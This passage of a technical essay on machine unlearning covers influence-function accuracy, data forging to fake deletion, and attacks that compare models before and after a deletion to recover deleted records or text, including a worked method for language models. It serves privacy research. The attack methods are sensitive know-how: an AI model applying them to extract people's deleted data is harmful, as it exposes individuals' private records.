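The influence function gives about half the true effect of removing one record and less than a twentieth of the effect of removing both. The Newton step is exact in both cases because the loss is quadratic. The rescaled influence function takes a separate Newton step for each record and adds the results, so it is exact for one record but doesn't account for the overlap between two.

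Influence functions have similar errors on real data. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from logistic regressions that classified images, sounds and emails. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled version stayed close to the result of retraining. The ordinary version did well when there were many more records than features or the penalty on large weights was strong. Their proof that the rescaled version works assumes that different records overlap little, so it does not cover duplicates.

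In a second paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, work out how the errors grow. They analyze a logistic regression with n records and d normally distributed features, from which an operator removes k records at random. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

Newton step error ≈ kd / n²,

gap between the influence function and the Newton step ≈ (k^1.5 · d^0.5 + k^0.5 · d^1.5) / n².

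If d is much larger than k, the Newton step is more accurate than influence functions by a factor of about √(d/k), which is ten for 1,000 features and ten removed records. However, the Newton step needs a new matrix inversion for each group, whereas influence functions can use the same one for every group.

Influence functions are better at ranking groups of training points by their effect than at estimating the size of each effect. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that predicted and actual effects correlated well on real datasets even when the errors were large. It also showed theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general.

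Picking out one record's influence often fails when the records in a group resemble one another. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) chose such groups and compared influence-function predictions with the results of retraining, using six combinations of model and dataset. On the harder combinations, the correlation for ordinary influence functions was close to zero. Adding a term for each pair of records, which reflects whether the two push the model's error in similar directions, raised the correlation by up to 0.67.

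Ignoring overlap can also lead to bad choices of training data. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 13,500 examples selected from a pool of 270,000. The model answered 47% of questions on a mathematics test correctly when the examples were selected at random, 19% when they were the ones with the highest individual influence scores, and 53% when the selection included the pairwise term.

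A group's total can be misleading in the opposite way if its members' effects cancel out. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, split random groups of handwritten digits into two clusters and found that the clusters often pushed the model in different directions. For a logistic regression with 30% of its data removed, an estimate with one adjustable weight for the whole group explained about 89% of the variation in the effects, while giving each cluster its own weight raised this to 94.5%. On two neural networks, the second weight added one percentage point or less. Choi and colleagues tested their predictions against a calculation that keeps the changed model close to the original, and actual retraining may give different results.

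Newer methods calculate the influence function through the whole training run. *MAGIC* (2025) presents one that predicts the effect of changes to the data almost exactly. It fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so the model's outputs depend only on which records it trained on. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one calculation takes about as much compute as training and predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data, but only for one chosen output. The method also needs smooth training, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that its validity depends on the training recipe.

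*MAGIC* lists near-perfect unlearning among its method's possible uses, but the method predicts an output after deletion, and an operator would still have to find weights that produce it. The method also predicts the effect of deleting a group by adding up separate influences. For the two identical records, even an influence function calculated exactly predicts a drop of 0.045 instead of 0.952.

### What the weights can prove

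Dependence on other data also makes deletion difficult to verify, because a model might have the same weights whether or not a certain record was in its training data. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a castle from toy bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and the castle uses only one, the builder can return the spare to whichever friend asks without changing the castle.

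Thudi and colleagues extend this to records that are not identical. Suppose a model predicts a single number, and one training step used the targets 1 and 5, whose average is 3. A step on two targets of 3 would have changed the weight by the same amount. If someone asks for the 5 to be deleted, a dishonest operator can leave the model unchanged and edit the training log to show the two 3s. An auditor who repeats the step will get the recorded weight. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they show that suitable substitutes can exist for ordinary neural network training.

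They conclude that neither a plausible training log nor weights that could have come from the remaining data prove that an operator has unlearned anything. They also conclude that an operator can only support the claim of having run a particular unlearning algorithm, and that an outsider has to be able to check this.

The argument is convincing about whether deletion can be proved, but it does not show that deletion is impossible. An honest operator who retrains a model without a particular record has deleted that record, even if nobody can confirm this from the weights. Nobody can confirm a past deletion from the array of a canonical hash table either, but anyone can look up A to check that it is not there now.

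Other researchers doubt that forging would work in practice. An auditor who repeats a training step on different hardware gets slightly different weights, so a forged step must stay within that variation. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that replacing a whole batch caused errors several orders of magnitude larger than this. But replacing only one record sometimes caused errors close to the normal level. That case is more relevant when one person asks for deletion, so the result is only partly reassuring.

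Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that suitable substitutes are rare. If a substitute has to match the original record's slope to within a tolerance ε, the volume of possible substitutes shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of features in a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. For linear regression, r is 2. With 22 features, halving the tolerance therefore cuts the bound by a factor of about 1,000. Dixit and colleagues argue that a forger would need unusual records, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests. Their probability bounds assume that the data are spread out, however, and a dataset with many duplicates contains ready-made substitutes.

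### Giving knowledge a place of its own

Ordinary training keeps no usable summary, so developers can try to confine what a model learns from certain records to chosen weights, then delete those weights. Whether this works depends on what the rest of the model does during training.

Suppose the training data are again 2, 4 and 9, and the developer wants to be able to delete the 9. The model has a shared weight, u, and a reserved weight, v. It predicts u for the 2 and the 4, and u + v for the 9. Only the 2 and the 4 may change u, and only the 9 may change v. Training gives u = 3 and v = 6. Deleting v leaves a model that predicts 3, exactly as retraining without the 9 would.

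Now suppose the developer first trains v on the 9, with u at 0, and leaves v switched on while training u on the 2 and the 4. Then v is 9, and u settles at −6, because −6 + 9 = 3. Deleting v leaves a model that predicts −6, even though the 9 never changed u directly. Restricting which weights a record may change is therefore not enough, because the shared weights also have to learn without relying on the reserved ones.

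FlexOlmo's separately trained experts come close to isolating the influence of whole datasets, and the per-user adapters in *Separable Expert Architecture* do the same for individual people.

A lookup memory such as SILO's datastore can separate individual records, because the stored text never changed the model's weights. When a memory's entries are themselves trained weights, several records may have adjusted the same entry, and clearing it would remove what the model learned from all of them. Removing only one record's share would again require a way to subtract it.

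## Whether retraining removes every trace

When a program cannot subtract a record's contribution from a model, the operator can still retrain the model without that record. In the hash table analogy, this corresponds to a rebuild, which leaves no sign of a deleted key in the new array.

A rebuild removes traces only from the array that the program still controls. The Robin Hood table held D, B, A and C before A was deleted, and D, B and C afterward. The second layout is canonical, so someone who reads only that array learns nothing about A. Someone who also copied the array before the deletion can compare the two and see that A is gone. Choosing a new hash function would rearrange the keys without hiding the deletion, because the reader can still list the keys in each copy. History independence allows this comparison because each reading still reveals only the table's contents at that moment.

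### Comparing a model before and after a deletion

Comparing a model's answers before and after a deletion can reveal the deleted record, even though the model does not list its records. The averaging model gave 5 when trained on 2, 4 and 9, and 3 after the exact deletion of the 9. Someone who saw both answers and knows that the number of records fell from three to two can calculate 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9.

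Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this exposure on linear image classifiers. They trained 256 classifiers on 2,500 photographs each, overfitting them deliberately so that there would be something to detect, and then used exact unlearning to remove 250 photographs from each. They report the results of membership tests as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen deleted photograph higher than a randomly chosen photograph from a comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

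On the original classifiers, a standard membership test reached an AUC of 0.813. On the new classifiers alone it reached 0.501, exactly as it did on retrained ones. A second test used both versions and scored each photograph by how much the classifier's squared error on it had changed. That test found the deleted photographs easily:

| Photographs deleted together | AUC with both versions | Deleted photographs found at a false alarm rate of 0.1% |
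|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9998 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 0.9974 | 61.5% |
| 50 | 0.987 | 27.8% |
| 250 | 0.953 | 10.7% |

Handling requests in batches therefore makes each person's removal somewhat harder to detect. Publishing only the predicted label, without scores, lowered the AUC to about 0.50 with ten classes and 0.54 with 100 classes, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not try stronger attacks designed to use only labels. The person running the test also needs a copy of the photograph, so the test can confirm a suspicion but cannot recover a picture that person doesn't have.

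*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), an early study of this leak, found that comparing the model before and after a deletion often worked better than an ordinary membership test on the original, especially for models that generalize well. An attacker can learn little about who was in such a model's training data until a deletion provides a second version to compare. A deletion request can therefore make it easier to detect that a person's data was used.

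With language models, a comparison can recover text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, combine the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible next word:

log q = log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new).

With w = 1, the score is the old model's probability. A larger w favors words that are more likely under the old model than under the new one. Suppose a deleted medical record says that a patient has asthma. After the patient's name, the old model gives "diabetes" a probability of 0.4 and "asthma" 0.3, while the new model gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The old model alone would pick "diabetes". With w = 2, the score is p_old² / p_new, which is 0.32 for "diabetes" and 0.9 for "asthma", so the attack picks the right word. The attack considers only words that are reasonably likely under the old model, because the formula can otherwise produce nonsense.

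Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same pretrained models without a tenth of the data. An attacker given the first half of each deleted passage tried to reproduce the second half word for word. On one dataset, with Phi-1.5, the smaller model, the attacker succeeded for 0.4% of passages using only the new version, 10.1% using only the old version, and 22.4% using both. For Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, the figures were 1.3%, 38.4% and 43.8%. Using both versions helped less when the old one had memorized more, because the old one alone then revealed most of the text the attacker could recover.

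In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that attackers can rarely make such comparisons, because operators normally overwrite the old model with the new one. This is a fair point about hosted services, but anyone who downloaded an open model may still have the old version. Wu and colleagues note that even with a hosted service, an attacker may have saved the old model's word probabilities during an earlier attempt.

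Zheng and colleagues also show that when an operator deletes a whole class, someone may be able to identify it without the old model. They infer which class is missing by examining the new model's weights, or by constructing typical inputs for each class and observing the model's responses. Retraining cannot prevent this in general, because a model usually handles a class it was not trained on differently from the classes it was trained on.

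### What exact unlearning promises

Defenders of exact unlearning can reply that its purpose was never to hide requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that exact means "as if never used". Gupta, Jung and colleagues use a one-sided definition in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) because they do not mind if an observer becomes confident that the operator retrained.

The reply seems right about what the term means. Nobody would say that a rebuild had failed because a stranger copied the old array a week earlier. A person who wants their data removed from a model can also decide to accept the risk that someone will compare the old and new versions, provided the operator explains that risk. Operators who want to hide the deletion itself need a further method, such as adding noise to every version they publish.

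But the reply covers only people who asked for deletion. It does not justify exposing anyone else.

### People who did not ask for deletion

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that exact retraining can expose people whose data remain, depending on what the operator publishes.

With an exact sum, people who delete their data learn nothing new about anyone else. Suppose an operator publishes the sum of 2, 4 and 9, which is 15, and then publishes 6 after the owner of the 9 leaves. Everyone can now work out the 9, but its owner learns nothing new about the other two people, because the owner could already have subtracted 9 from 15.

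A median is different because deleting one person's record can reveal another person's data. Suppose an operator publishes the median of five salaries, in thousands: 30, 42, 47, 55 and 80. The median is 47. The person who earns 80 asks for deletion, and the operator correctly publishes the median of the remaining four, taking the lower of the two middle values. The new median is 42, the salary of someone who did not ask for deletion. The person who left could not have learned that salary from the first release.

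The same can happen with a simple machine learning method. The k-means algorithm divides records into groups and publishes the average of each group, called its center. It assigns every record to the nearest center, recomputes the averages and repeats until nothing changes. Take the numbers 0, 2, 7, 10 and 14, and two groups:

| | Left group | Center | Right group | Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
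| Before | 0, 2, 7 | 3 | 10, 14 | 12 |
| After deleting 14 | 0, 2 | 1 | 7, 10 | 8.5 |

Deleting the 14 pulls the right-hand center to the left, and the 7 changes groups. An attacker who knows the group sizes can calculate that the left group's total fell from 3 × 3 = 9 to 2 × 1 = 2, so the number that moved must be 7. Cohen and colleagues explain how an attacker can often work out the group sizes from the centers, and they recovered other people's records this way in simulations.

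One could object that an exact median reveals somebody's salary even without deletions, so the operator should not have published it. To address this, Cohen and colleagues prove in the published version of the paper that deletion can break the privacy of a task that was safe before.

Their first construction is a statistic that counts how many values occur 2, 5, 8 or more times, in steps of three. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, so a little noise protects everyone in a single release. Now suppose an attacker has submitted 30 copies of every possible value, and each honest person has submitted one value that no other honest person has. The attacker proceeds as follows:

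1. Choose a set of values and delete two copies of each, leaving 28.
2. Read the new statistic. A chosen value that an honest person also holds now occurs 29 times and counts, because 29 is two more than a multiple of three. A chosen value that nobody else holds occurs 28 times and does not count. Values outside the set occur 30 or 31 times and do not count either.
3. Delete one more copy of each chosen value, leaving 27, and start again with another set.

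Each round reveals roughly how many honest people's values are in the chosen set. With enough well-chosen sets, the attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset, unless the noise is so large that the statistic becomes inaccurate.

This version requires the attacker to own far more records than everyone else combined. In the final theorem, each release contains the answers to a batch of questions about the data, and the number of dummy records determines which batch. The attacker steps through the batches by deleting dummies. The number of dummies needed can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows. The theorem applies to any method that keeps solving the task accurately after each deletion, so a cleverer unlearning algorithm would not prevent the attack.

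The task was designed for the proof, and nobody would normally publish such a statistic, so the theorem does not show that deletions from an image classifier expose everyone left in the data. Experiments give some evidence of a milder effect in classifiers. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) finds that access to both the original and the unlearned model makes it considerably easier for an attacker to tell that a remaining record was in the training data.

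Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects the people who remain. An algorithm A is undeleted-safe for k deletions if some procedure Sim can imitate everything it publishes, using only the first release and the deleted records:

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, y_k) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, y_k)).

The right side shows the real releases, where A(D, y₁) is the output after y₁ is deleted, and so on. If Sim can produce a sequence with almost the same distribution, the later releases reveal nothing about the remaining people that an attacker could not already have worked out. Exact sums meet this condition because Sim only has to subtract the deleted values, but exact medians do not.

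Under the definition, the operator of a method based on sums can add noise to the sums once, at the start, and then subtract deleted records exactly. The noise protects the people whose records remain and does not have to grow with the number of deletions.

The definition does not protect the people who leave, and an operator who ignores every deletion request satisfies it, so it has to accompany a standard for deletion. Perfect retraining satisfies deletion-as-control, so that standard does not exclude these attacks. The stricter standard of Garg and colleagues does, but it also forbids publishing an exact sum.

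### Protecting a whole series of releases

Kaplan and colleagues try to protect both the people who leave and the people who stay. They start from retroactive data structures, which let a program cancel an operation in the past and then give the answers that follow from the revised history. Their private retroactive algorithms must meet two conditions:

- If two histories have the same surviving data from some moment on, all answers from that moment on must have the same joint distribution.
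- Adding or removing a single operation anywhere in the history may hardly change the distribution of the whole series of answers.

Retraining with fresh random choices satisfies the first condition. The second condition is differential privacy applied to all the releases together, so it also limits what someone can learn by comparing them. One person's arrival and departure are two operations, so the guarantee for that person is somewhat weaker than for a single operation.

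If an operator adds the same noise to a sum each time they publish it, anyone can subtract the release after a deletion from the one before it and recover the deleted number exactly. Drawing new noise for each release prevents this exact recovery, but someone can still remove most of the noise by averaging many releases.

Kaplan and colleagues solve this with an older method that attaches noise to stretches of time. With eight releases, the sixth includes the noise for steps 1–4 and 5–6. The seventh includes those two plus the noise for step 7, and the eighth includes only the noise for steps 1–8. The difference between any two successive releases therefore includes some noise, yet each release has few noise terms, at most 11 for 1,024 releases. The noise never depends on the data, so the method is already retroactive. Kaplan and colleagues find that some existing private clustering algorithms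 are also retroactive.

Combining the conditions sometimes reduces accuracy. An algorithm that counts how many different values a dataset contains can be private and quite accurate if people only add data. A retroactive algorithm can't benefit from this simple history, because a much more complicated one could end with the same surviving data and would have to give the same answers. Its error is therefore as large for the simple history as for the complicated one.

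The results cover sums, counts and clustering, but Kaplan and colleagues do not offer a method for training neural networks. A hash table cannot meet the second condition because its lookups must be exact.

### Requests that depend on earlier models

People may ask for deletion because of something a published model revealed about them. Their requests then depend on the model's random choices, and this can break a method that reuses those choices.

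Gupta and colleagues show this for SISA, which splits the data into shards at random and keeps the split. Suppose two shards each hold 10 men and 10 women, and the published models reveal who is in which. All the men in shard 1 and all the women in shard 2 then ask for deletion. SISA updates both models correctly, but shard 1 now contains only women and shard 2 only men. If retraining assigned each of the 20 remaining people to a shard by coin toss, this split would occur about once in a million times. The split is therefore evidence of the deletions, even though no deleted record influences either model. Gupta and colleagues also carried out a practical attack of this kind on three image datasets.

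Methods that make no random choices, or make new ones after each request, avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that SISA is also safe if the shards are fixed and training is deterministic, because retraining would then use the same split. The same is true of a hash table that keeps its hash function. For SISA with random shards, Gupta and colleagues propose adding noise to the published predictions so that they reveal little about the split. In their experiments, less noise than the proof requires defeated the attacks.

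Deletion requests can also carry information about a deleted record into the remaining data. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves that a method can satisfy the definition of Gupta and colleagues and still badly expose deleted records. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, someone reads Alice's post on a bulletin board. If it mentions Bob, they arrange for Alice and then Bob to be deleted. Otherwise, they arrange for Alice and then Charlie to be deleted. Bob's absence then reveals that Alice's post mentioned him. Retraining on the remaining data preserves this trace, and so does a canonical hash table.

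### Traces outside the retrained weights

An operator can also retrain the weights but overlook something else that the deleted record affected. The new model may then differ from one trained as if the record had never been used, which would be a failure of exact unlearning even if exact unlearning does not guarantee secrecy.

Settings such as the penalty on large weights are easy to miss. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues deleted labeled photographs one at a time and reselected the penalty each time, the best choice changed in 6% of cases for one type of model and 20% for another. In those cases, retraining with the old penalty would have produced a different model. The choice of penalty itself carries little information, at most three bits when there are eight options.

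Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to correct a similar oversight in their own experiments, which at first multiplied all the image features by a constant calculated from 2,000 training photographs. Deleting one of those photographs did not change the constant, so the update matched retraining only if the retraining used the same constant. They repeated the main experiments with a constant calculated from random noise.

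Saved files can hold much more. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) describes SISA's reliance on saved checkpoints. If the operator keeps a checkpoint that the deleted record influenced, anyone who obtains it can make the before-and-after comparison that Wu and colleagues used.

Even the stored data that makes exact deletion fast can retain traces of past deletions. After a deletion, the program of Bhattacharjee and colleagues lowers the stored margins of the images it did not recheck, to allow for the change in the weights. The published model is the same as a retrained one, but the stored margins depend on past requests, so the internal state would fail a test of history independence, as an array with tombstones would.

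A deleted record can also affect a retrained model through labels that an earlier model produced. Suppose the old averaging model labeled a new case before the 9 was deleted, and the developer added its answer, 5, to the dataset. Retraining without the 9 now averages 2, 4 and 5 and gives about 3.67, whereas it would give 3 without the label that the 9 helped to produce. The 9 no longer appears in any file, so searching for it would not reveal the problem. The operator has to know which labels came from the old model and either remove them or produce them again.
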